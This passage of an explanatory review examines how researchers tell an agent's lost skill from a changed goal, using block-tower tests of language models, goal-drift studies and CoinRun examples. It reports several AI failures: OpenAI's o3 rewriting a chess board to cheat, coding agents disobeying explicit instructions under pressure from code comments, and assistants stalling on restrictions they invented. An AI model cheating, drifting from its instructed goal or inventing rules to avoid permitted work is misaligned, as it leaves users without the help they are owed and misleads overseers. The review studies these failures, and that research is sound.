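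$$\text{goal-directedness}=\frac{A-B}{P-B}$$

Here $A$ is the model's actual average return on the whole task, $B$ is the average return of a policy that acts at random, and $P$ is the predicted return, the highest average return that any policy with the model's level of skill could get.

Suppose a random policy gets 12 points on a task, and experimenters predict from a model's skills that it will get 18, but it gets 15. Its goal-directedness is (15 − 12)/(18 − 12) = 0.5. If a less skilled model has a predicted score of 15 and also gets 15, its goal-directedness is 1. The two models do equally well on the task, but only the second makes full use of its skills. A negative value means a model does worse than random, and a value above 1 means the experimenters underestimated its skills.

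Like the scaled scores for game agents, this score places performance between two references, but the upper reference depends on the model's own skills. Maximum entropy goal-directedness does not adjust for an agent's skills, and tends to fall when the agent lacks them.

### Predicting the height of a tower

The simplest task is set in a text-based world with three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. The model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The prompt explains that repeated measurements help. For example, if one block is 8 cm high and another 8.5 cm, a single measurement of each puts them in the wrong order about a third of the time. Averaging nine measurements of each cuts this to about a tenth.

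To find out how well a model can measure, Everitt and colleagues gave it the separate task of estimating one block's height, and recorded its errors. They then ran a simulation that repeats these steps 10,000 times:

1. Take the block heights from one of the model's real attempts at the tower task, along with the height of the tower it built.
2. For each block, draw one of the recorded errors at random and add it to the true height. This gives an estimate that the model might have made.
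3. Choose the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights.
4. Add up the true heights of those two blocks to get the predicted tower.
5. Pick two blocks at random and add up their heights to get the random tower.

The formula uses the average heights of the actual, predicted and random towers. Suppose the blocks are 9.0, 8.6 and 7.0 cm high and the simulation draws measurement errors of +0.1, −0.9 and +0.9 cm. The estimates are then 9.1, 7.7 and 7.9 cm, so the simulated agent stacks the first and third blocks. Its tower is 16.0 cm high, although the first two blocks would have reached 17.6 cm. Such mistakes lower the predicted height for a model that measures badly, so the score does not penalize the model for them.

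Three other tasks use the same method with more subtasks. In one, the model knows the heights and has to divide all the blocks into two towers so that the shorter one is as tall as possible. The subtasks are listing possible arrangements, working out their heights and picking the best. The next task also requires the model to build the towers. Each action has a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and each update has a 20% chance of including a distracting excerpt from Wikipedia. The last task combines everything and hides the heights, so the model has to measure the blocks first.

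### What the models did

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They excluded models trained to reason at length because these often made up the environment's replies. They ran each model on every task and subtask with 30 random seeds for each number of blocks. All eight models have since been superseded, and nobody appears to have repeated the block-tower test on newer ones.

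Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one attempt, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but it built its towers without doing so, and they were not the best possible.

Most models did not fully use their skills. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their scores on the tasks that involved measuring were not clearly below 1. Both also scored very high on building two towers from blocks of known height, although neither did that task perfectly. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building an arrangement specified in the prompt, but no better than the other models when it also had to choose the arrangement, so its goal-directedness was lower.

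Language models often do worse with long texts, which could explain a shortfall on larger tasks. To check this, Everitt and colleagues had the Gemini models do the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, so text length did not fully explain the shortfall. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception, and did worse in long conversations on the combined task with four or more blocks.

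Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller two-block towers when prompted to "really go for it" and shorter ones when told that its answer didn't matter. The improvement with encouragement is further evidence of unused skill, since those few words can hardly have taught the model to measure. Even with encouragement, its towers remained well below the predicted height.

### How far to trust the prediction

The method assumes that subtasks need less motivation than the whole task. If a model is careless even when it has only one block to measure, the experimenters will underestimate its skill and overestimate its goal-directedness. In the example with 12, 18 and 15 points, lowering the prediction from 18 to 16 raises the goal-directedness score from 0.5 to 0.75.

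Everitt and colleagues argue that their results support the assumption that models use their full skill on the subtasks, because otherwise the length of the text would explain any shortfall on the whole task. However, a shortfall shows only that a model used more of its skill on the subtasks than on the whole task, and it may still have held some back on the subtasks. They also treat the number of measurements in the height-estimation subtask as a separate sign of goal-directedness. If that number reflects motivation, then the errors in the same subtask do too, and don't measure skill alone. The goal-directedness scores of the less persistent models are therefore probably too high. The study also left out attempts that took too many steps, which may have raised the scores of the smaller models.

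A second assumption is that the model knows how to combine the subtasks. Judging from the logs, the models nearly always had the right idea, although in three of the four tasks some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. This assumption is harder to defend for longer tasks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in language-model agents, concludes that skill at subtasks does not reliably lead to success on the whole task, since agents often get most of the individual steps right and still fail.

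Some of these failures are small errors adding up over many steps, as they do over many hazards in CoinRun. The block-tower simulation accounts for this because it carries errors from one subtask into the next. But it doesn't account for poor judgement about which subtask to do when, and a model that lacked this skill would look as if it weren't trying.

Chance can also produce a shortfall. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports 515 model-task pairs in which the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. The paper classes the failures as ones of reliability rather than capability because neither the model nor the task had changed, although a half-learned skill would also give mixed results. Similarly, a goal-directedness of 0.5 could mean that a model uses its skills fully in half of its attempts and not at all in the rest.

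Finally, the score covers only the goal in the prompt, so a low score doesn't show that the model is pursuing some other goal. A model might measure each block once instead of ten times because developers trained it to keep its answers short and finish quickly, but it might also have a habit of using each tool once, or misjudge how noisy the measurements are. To attribute a goal to the model, an experimenter would have to specify the goal and test for it directly. For instance, a model trying to keep its output short should measure less often when each measurement requires it to write more.

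### Adding a distribution shift

The block-tower study compares small tasks with large ones, without a change between training and test. It can therefore show that a model isn't using its skills, but a test for goal misgeneralization also has to show what the model uses them for.

To add a shift, researchers could fine-tune a model on towers in which the tall blocks are always red, then test it with short red blocks and tall blue ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this kind of change a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) describes ways to plant patterns like the link between height and color in a language model's training data. In one, the correct answers to questions about a document tend to include an irrelevant date, so the model may learn to add dates instead of answering correctly.

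Suppose the test has two red blocks of 6 cm and two blue blocks of 9 cm. A random two-block tower averages 15 cm, and a model that measures well should build one of about 18 cm. If the model stacks the red blocks, its tower is 12 cm high and its goal-directedness is (12 − 15)/(18 − 15) = −1. A merely careless model would usually score between 0 and 1. If the model still estimates heights as accurately as it did before the shift, it has kept its measuring skill. A near-perfect score on "use the red blocks" would then show that this is the proxy it is pursuing.

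Shah and colleagues ran an earlier experiment with a shift of this kind, but checked skill only informally. They prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, to work out expressions such as x + y − 3. The prompt contained an instruction to answer once all the values were known, and ten sample dialogues in which the computer asks for exactly two unknown values before it answers. Gopher also generated the right questions when an expression had one or three unknowns. But when the expression was 6 + 2, it generated the question "What's 6?" and gave the correct answer only after the user replied.

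Shah and colleagues repeated the test with 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns and concluded that the model's goal was to ask at least one question before answering. The results for expressions with one unknown support this conclusion because they rule out a simpler explanation, that the model always asks two questions.

Gopher could evidently still do arithmetic. It gave the right answer in all three published dialogues without unknowns, although in another dialogue it gave 6 + (−4) as −4. It is unclear whether Gopher could tell that 6 was already a known value, which is a separate skill. An experimenter could test this by asking it to list the unknowns in each expression. Adding a sample dialogue without unknowns to the prompt would test whether a small prompt change is enough to fix the problem, a kind of tuning that the paper's definition of capability allows.

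### Drifting away from a goal

A language-model agent may also start a long task with the right goal but gradually depart from it, which researchers call goal drift. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They gave each model a goal in its prompt, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund, and used emails and news articles to pressure it to pursue profit instead.

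Each model also managed the fund without this pressure. If it put a share $\phi_b$ of its budget into suitable stocks in this baseline run and a share $\phi_e$ under pressure, its drift is

$$\max(0,\;\phi_b-\phi_e)$$

A fall from 80% to 60% therefore gives a drift of 0.2. The baseline serves the same purpose as the separate subtasks in the block-tower study, because a model that is bad at picking low-emission stocks will do badly in both runs.

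In other runs, the model had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions, which included selling its high-emission stocks. Models failed more by keeping unsuitable stocks than by buying new ones. The baseline is a weaker control for these runs because it started with an empty portfolio, so it didn't test whether the model could sell off many unsuitable stocks.

Arike and colleagues also replaced the model's earlier replies with random text, and drift increased as they added more of it. They take this as suggestive evidence that drift comes from copying patterns in the preceding text. But a model that copies gibberish makes no trades, which counts as maximum drift. A high score can therefore come from a breakdown as well as from a change of goal. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) raises a similar problem with drift scores. It distinguishes agents that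 no longer have the goal in their context from agents that still have it but have lost track of which object it refers to.

The original study tested models that are now old, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift under the same kind of pressure in newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Several of them did drift when they took over a fund from an older model that had already drifted. Some of these models identified the correct goal but still failed to pursue it effectively. When the goal switched from cutting emissions to making profit, they put new money into profitable stocks but did not sell the stocks they already held.

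Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions were explicit and the same models recovered fully in other settings. The recovery is some evidence that the models had the skill, but one of those settings was sorting a queue of hospital patients, which is simpler than managing a fund. Giving each model the same portfolio without the earlier conversation would be a better test. If it then sold the unsuitable stocks, the conversation must have caused the failure. Failures caused by unclear instructions can also look like drift. GPT-5-mini drifted less when the prompt stated that the whole budget, including stocks it already held, had to serve the goal.

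Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, came closer to ruling out a lack of skill. Their agents wrote code that handled user data, with instructions either to anonymize the data or to leave it raw. The code required for the two instructions differed only in whether one option was set to true or false. In some runs, the existing code contained comments in favor of the opposite choice. When told to leave the data raw, GPT-5 mini complied without the comments but nearly always disobeyed with them. When told to anonymize the data, it almost never disobeyed, with or without the comments. The two settings are equally easy to type, so a lack of skill can't explain the difference.

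Another of their tasks gave less clear results. The agents had to copy passwords from their instructions into the code, and two of the three models increasingly failed to do so even without any pressure. A second language model looked for violations that the agents openly planned, and its results did not match these failures. Saebo and colleagues therefore suspect that the agents were failing to follow the instruction rather than rejecting it. This seems plausible, since copying a password requires the agent to retrieve an exact string from much earlier in the text.

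### Knowing what to do without doing it

Arghal and colleagues first checked whether a language model could use a key, then tested whether a useless key would distract it. In one set of grids, the model had to collect a key and open a door to reach its goal, and it succeeded every time. Other grids had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. If the key had no effect, the model should pick it up about half the time, but it did so in 67.3% of attempts. It reached the goal in 71.4% of attempts with the key present and 75.5% without it. With only about 100 attempts of each kind, the difference in success rates could easily be chance.

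*OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including versions of Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra, as personal assistants. Each simulation covers 60 days of someone's life and contains 24 problems that the assistant has to discover and deal with, such as an insurer demanding a payment that the bank has already made. The researchers ran six systems three times in each of eight simulations. They scored several stages of each problem separately, and three of those stages appear here.

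| System | Well-founded judgement in time | Suitable action | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 77.8% | 68.6% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek | 78.1% | 57.1% | 48.3% |
| Fable | 54.9% | 40.6% | 36.1% |
| Qwen | 54.3% | 40.8% | 35.8% |
| Gemini | 48.1% | 37.5% | 30.7% |
| Grok | 50.2% | 28.0% | 23.6% |

Astra and DeepSeek recognized problems in time about equally often, but Astra acted on them more often. Astra ran in different software from the other five systems, which may account for part of its lead. Grok took no suitable action in 128 of the 289 cases where it had reached a well-founded judgement in time. In 49.5% of failures across all six systems, the assistant had obtained all the main facts before the deadline.

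These stage scores come from the task itself, so they don't show whether a system that recognized a problem also had the skill to act on it. Repeated runs give better evidence. Zhang and colleagues compared three runs per problem for the five systems that shared the same software. In 301 system-problem pairs, the system had the facts and a sound judgement in time in all three runs. Of these pairs, 119 had only one or two successful runs, and 39 had none. In the 119 pairs, the system had shown that it could solve the problem. DeepSeek, for example, noticed the same conflict between pension records in all three runs. It took a step to protect the user's record in two of them, but in the third it waited for another document and never acted.

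Some assistants also held back because of restrictions they had invented. One recorded a rejected request as an instruction to wait for another record, and was still waiting days later. In a follow-up experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave assistants a note that wrongly forbade them to contact someone. Once the researchers corrected the note, the assistants made the inquiry, so they had the skill to ask and the false note had been stopping them.

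## Cases where a lost skill and a changed goal look alike

The false note was easy to diagnose because the researchers had written it themselves. Usually nobody knows which of an agent's beliefs about its surroundings are wrong, and a mistaken belief can produce the same behaviour as a different goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this problem. They wanted to know whether a machine could work out what people want by watching them, but the argument applies to any agent. It splits behaviour into a reward function $R$, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner $p$, which turns that into a policy $\pi$ with whatever skills and blind spots the agent has:

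$$p(R)=\pi$$

An observer who knows an agent's whole policy $\pi$ still cannot determine which reward function $R$ and planner produced it, because for every $R$ some planner produces $\pi$. A mouse that always goes to the corner may want the corner and plan well, want cheese and mistake the corner for it, or want to avoid the corner and always pick the worst move.

Preferring simple explanations does not settle whether the mouse wants to reach the corner or avoid it. If $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then $(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$. The explanation that the mouse wants to avoid the corner is therefore only two minus signs more complicated than the explanation that it wants to reach it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add assumptions that no amount of observation can supply.

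Experimenters who train their own agents can add some fairly safe assumptions, for example, that an agent that plays well in training isn't trying to lose. This assumption rules out the mouse that always picks the worst move, but not the one that mistakes the corner for cheese.

### Coins the agent may not recognize

An agent that runs past a displaced coin in CoinRun raises the same doubt. It may have no interest in coins, or it may seek coins but recognize them only beside the end wall. Here is what each reading predicts for three tests:

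| Test | Seeks coins, recognizes them only beside the wall | Recognizes coins, heads for the end anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Make the displaced coin invisible | Collects about as many coins as before | Collects about as many coins as before |
| Put the coin in the agent's path | Runs into it by accident | Runs into it by accident |
| Search the network for the displaced coin | Finds little or nothing | Finds the coin's position |

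The top two tests can't separate the readings. The nearly identical scores that Shah and colleagues got with visible and invisible coins fit both.

Searching the network is more useful, but the result could still be ambiguous. A probe might find nothing only because it was too weak. Some signal is also likely whether or not the skill was lost, because convolutional layers apply the same pattern detectors to every part of the screen. A detector that responds to a coin beside the wall will probably respond to one elsewhere, much as the channels in Mini and colleagues' maze network did for cheese. Later layers might still fail to identify the object as the thing that used to end the level.

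A better test would recreate the familiar surroundings in a level that forks into two short ledges, equally long and equally dangerous. Each ledge would end in a wall, with a coin at only one of them, and both walls would have to be on screen when the agent chooses. An agent that recognizes coins beside walls and seeks them should take the ledge with the coin, and should switch ledges when the experimenter moves the coin to the other one. If the agent is only looking for a wall, the coin's location should not affect its choice.

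If the agent ignores the coin even here, it may never have learned to recognize coins, because it could do well by using the wall alone. In that case, it had no coin-recognition skill to lose. If the agent plays exactly as before when researchers remove the coin from ordinary training levels, it did not need to see the coin to do well.

### When the proxy is easier to reach

Success at a proxy goal is weaker evidence of retained competence if the proxy takes less skill than the intended goal. Suppose a mouse in a maze takes the correct turn at each junction with a probability of 0.99 in training and 0.93 at test. If there are three junctions on the way to the corner, its success rate at reaching the corner falls from 97% to 80%. If there are twelve junctions on the way to the cheese, a mouse that wanted the cheese would reach it 89% of the time in training and only 42% at test. An experimenter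 who measured only trips to the corner would underestimate how much skill the mouse had lost.

Some successes may not require the agent to see its target. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents trained in the original mazes, where the target was often invisible, may have learned a search rule such as following the left-hand wall. In their own small mazes, some agents averaged about 38 steps when both objects were invisible, compared with 96 for a random policy, so those agents had some way of finding objects they could not see.

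The remedy is to match the difficulty of the two targets, but targets that look equally easy to a person may not be equally easy for a network. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used clearly visible objects, yet agents that preferred a red line to a green one on a black background had lost some of their skill, while those that preferred the green line had not. The researchers suspect that the colours of the walls or the mouse caused the difference. A good check would be to train a separate group of agents to reach each target in the test mazes and see whether both groups become equally good at it.

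In CoinRun the two targets also require different skills, so matching the overall success rates would not be enough. Researchers could match the skills one at a time by using levels where the same climb leads to either target.

### Goals chosen after watching the agent

Observers usually decide what an agent is pursuing after they have seen what it does. If they consider enough goals, one of them will probably fit. Suppose an agent has lost its skills and wanders, and each candidate goal independently has a 5% chance of fitting its path by accident. With 20 candidates, there is a 64% chance that at least one fits.

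In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticize research on whether language models scheme against their developers for inferring intent from behavior that could be a mistake. In one of their examples, models played chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as evidence of cheating. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, although it might equally have played a bad move.

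This research has been compared with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and her observers took this as a compound she had invented, but they had no estimate of how often such a pair would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. Terrace also considered the possibility that the apes signed more or less at random until they got a treat.

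Writing down the rival goals and their predictions before the test makes it much harder to invent a goal afterwards that explains accidental behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues recommend preregistering such plans, along with control conditions and counts of how often the behaviour occurs. The permeable wall in CoinRun was a good test because the goals "move right" and "go to the wall" predicted different behaviour. Experimenters who have already watched the agent can still choose a goal using half of the levels and test it on the other half.

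This matters most when there is a lot of data to search. Ramanauskas and Şimşek looked for oddities in 11,264 measurements, 22 for each of 512 agents. One agent slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan, which no consistent ranking allows. The preferences were so weak that the researchers attributed them to chance.

A vague hypothesis also has an unfair advantage. Arghal and colleagues found that a language model's moves fitted the real grid better than the map they had decoded from its activations. When they allowed for imprecision in the decoded map by accepting 3, 5 or 10 candidate positions for the model and the goal, the decoded map fitted better. Some of that improvement is probably automatic, since each extra position gives a move another way to count as optimal. Allowing the same number of alternative positions on the real grid would make the comparison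 fairer.

### One hundred episodes counted two ways

Real agents seldom do the same thing every time. Suppose an experimenter tests a CoinRun agent on 100 levels with displaced coins, and in 36 of them the coin happens to lie on the direct route to the end of the level.

| Outcome | Coin on the route | Coin off the route | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets the coin | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| Reaches the end without it | 2 | 32 | 34 |
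| Dies | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Gets stuck | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| All levels | 36 | 64 | 100 |

If we count every episode, capability failure is the most common result. The agent died or got stuck in 36 episodes and reached the end without the coin in 34.

Another experimenter might exclude levels where the coin is on the route, because the agent would hit it by accident, and episodes where the agent reached neither target. That leaves 40 episodes. The agent went to the end in 32 of them, or 80%, which meets Ramanauskas and Şimşek's threshold for a full preference. If it had gone to the coin instead in one more episode, the figure would have been 77.5%, below the threshold.

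Both counts are reasonable. The first measures how often each kind of failure happens, and the second measures where the agent goes when it doesn't die or get stuck. Neither shows whether the shift damaged the agent's skills. Testing that requires running the agent on the same layouts with the coin back at the end. If it dies or gets stuck in 34 of those, the shift has done almost no harm. If it does so in 10, the displaced coin accounts for most of the deaths and delays. The eight coins off the route also need to be compared with runs where the coins are invisible. If the agent would have hit only one of them in those runs, it was probably going after some of the others.

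Publishing the whole table lets readers try other ways of counting. In their yellow gem experiment, Langosco and colleagues say that the agent occasionally got stuck in a corner but don't say how often, so readers can't work out its overall failure rate.

Averages can mislead in the same way. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measure skill by the mean number of steps, and note that an agent could have a mean of 200 and a median of 4. An agent would come close to this if it took 4 steps in 60% of mazes and timed out after 500 in the rest. Its mean would be about twice that of a random policy, even though it navigated most mazes perfectly. They found that this was rare, but a plot of all the episode lengths would reveal any such cases.

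### How researchers found the published cases

Clean examples may be common in papers because researchers looked for them. In a comment on *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post about the paper by Shah and colleagues, Shah described from memory how much work the examples took.

Only the example with arithmetic expressions worked immediately. Monster Gridworld took a fair amount of adjustment before the agent navigated competently. At first the agent ran away from the monsters instead of collecting shields, so the team made the monsters faster. In another version the agent moved somewhat randomly, perhaps because the apples and shields were so close together that planning a route had little benefit. Tree Gridworld began as a similar game with shields, but the agents typically didn't learn to collect them, and the team eventually removed them.

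Other ideas were left out of the paper. For one of them, the team guessed that a language model that had summarized news articles might learn that stating real-world facts is important, and would then invent facts when summarizing essays that contained none. The model sometimes made up facts, but Shah's overall impression was that "it does weird stuff", not that it competently pursued a wrong goal.

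So the retained skill in these examples is partly a result of how the team chose and adjusted them. If researchers try 20 set-ups, get incoherent behaviour in 15 and publish the other 5, every published example will show misgeneralization with intact skills. The examples can still prove that such failures happen, since one sound case is enough for that, but nobody can use them to estimate how often skills survive a shift. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest picking features that stayed fixed in training, varying each one at test time, and counting how many lead to misgeneralization.

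Two of the cases needed no adjustment, but neither is clear-cut. One is the sphere agent, which may never have been able to search for the right order by itself. The other is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It still gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. The model could plainly write a useful answer, but OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers during training to put helpfulness first, so they might have given this one a high score. If so, the training reward was at fault, and the model had not misgeneralized. One InstructGPT author guessed that the scores would have varied between raters.

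### Image classifiers and a skill that cannot fail

Shah and colleagues also reinterpret four image classifiers from earlier research as cases of goal misgeneralization:

- A classifier for skin cancer was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture.
- A classifier for pneumonia was more likely to report the disease in X-rays from hospitals with sicker patients.
- A classifier that its makers claimed could recognize criminals from their faces may have been detecting whether people were smiling.
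- A classifier for wolves and huskies, which researchers had deliberately trained on wolves in snow, answered "wolf" whenever it saw snow.

For all four, they list the retained skill as "image feature detection". That is too loose to test, because any classifier that responds to anything in a picture would qualify. The relevant skill for the first classifier is telling malignant lesions from benign ones, and detecting rulers is not evidence of that.

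Langosco and colleagues explain why skill and goal are easier to tell apart in agents that act. In a game, skill roughly corresponds to understanding how the environment works, and the goal corresponds to the reward. An agent can show skill by dodging saws, wherever it is going. A classifier gives only one answer per picture, so it has no other behavior that could show its skill separately from its goal.

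A narrower skill is still testable. Suppose an experimenter collects 400 pictures, 100 for each combination of ruler and diagnosis, and the classifier answers "malignant" for these numbers:

| | Malignant lesion | Benign lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 95 | 80 |
| No ruler | 45 | 10 |

The classifier relies heavily on rulers, but it also responds to the lesions. Without a ruler, it flags 45 malignant lesions and only 10 benign ones, so it must have kept some ability to tell them apart. If the two numbers in each row had been equal, the classifier might have been unable to tell the lesions apart, or it might have had that ability without using it. The experimenter could then keep the network's internal features fixed and train only a new final layer on pictures without rulers. Good results would suggest that the features already distinguish the lesions, as long as the same procedure works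 much worse on a network with random weights.

### Whether anyone can measure goals objectively

All these remedies assume that it makes sense to ask which goal an agent has. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that this question has no objective answer. In one of its examples, a maze contains no cheese, so every path is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, and wandering at random looks the same as the best possible search. In another, the cheese is a black hole that will swallow the mouse whichever way it turns, so every move is again equally good. Whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how the observer sets up the model.

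Goals can also be more or less specific. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, cheese now, or just food, and one can always add another condition. Looking inside a network may not reveal its goal, because different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways. The paper describes training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and using classifiers to try to tell from the weights which task each had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This experiment seems a weaker objection than the examples, though, since running the networks on a few inputs from each task would probably have shown which one they had learned.

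The problem is worse for language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that we can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and then infer what it believes from what it does. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain. Several similar sets of beliefs may predict the same behaviour, and there may be no fact about which set the model has.

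An experimenter can diagnose a failure without identifying a unique goal. "Get the coin" and "reach the end" predict different behaviour whenever the coin is off the route, so an experimenter can count which prediction comes true more often. That comparison works whether the agent is pursuing the end, the wall or the right-hand side of the screen. Survival per hazard can be measured without naming any goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* is consistent with this approach, since it accepts that several interpretations can be valid if each predicts well, and that the measures may be useful tools in suitable settings.

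Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how far such predictions can go. They assume that the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve, and that the agent knows exactly what its actions do in training. Suppose it chooses between actions 0 and 1, and the outcome $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. At test, something in the environment, $Z$, is fixed at the value $z$. The smallest advantage that the agent could expect from action 1, given everything seen in training, is

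$$\Delta_{\min}=P_1(Z=z,\,Y=1)+P_0(Z=z,\,Y=0)-1$$

where $P_1$ and $P_0$ are the probabilities in training when the agent takes action 1 or 0. If this number is above zero, the observer can rule out action 0. Otherwise, the agent might have beliefs that fit all its training and still lead it to prefer action 0.

In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and a second drug then changes every patient's blood pressure. The smallest possible advantage is −0.4 for one treatment and −0.8 for the other, so the observer can't rule out either, even though the observer knows the system's goal. By the same formula, if displaced coins made up 2% of training levels whichever action the agent took, the two probabilities could add up to at most 0.04, and the smallest advantage could be at most −0.96. For $\Delta_{\min}$ to be positive, the test situation would have to make up more than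 half of training.

That is a worst case over every set of beliefs the agent could have. Real networks can do much better, as Langosco and colleagues' agents did when the coin was placed randomly in 2% of training levels. But the formula shows that even competent behaviour in training is not enough to tell us whether an agent will recognize and fetch a coin in a new place.
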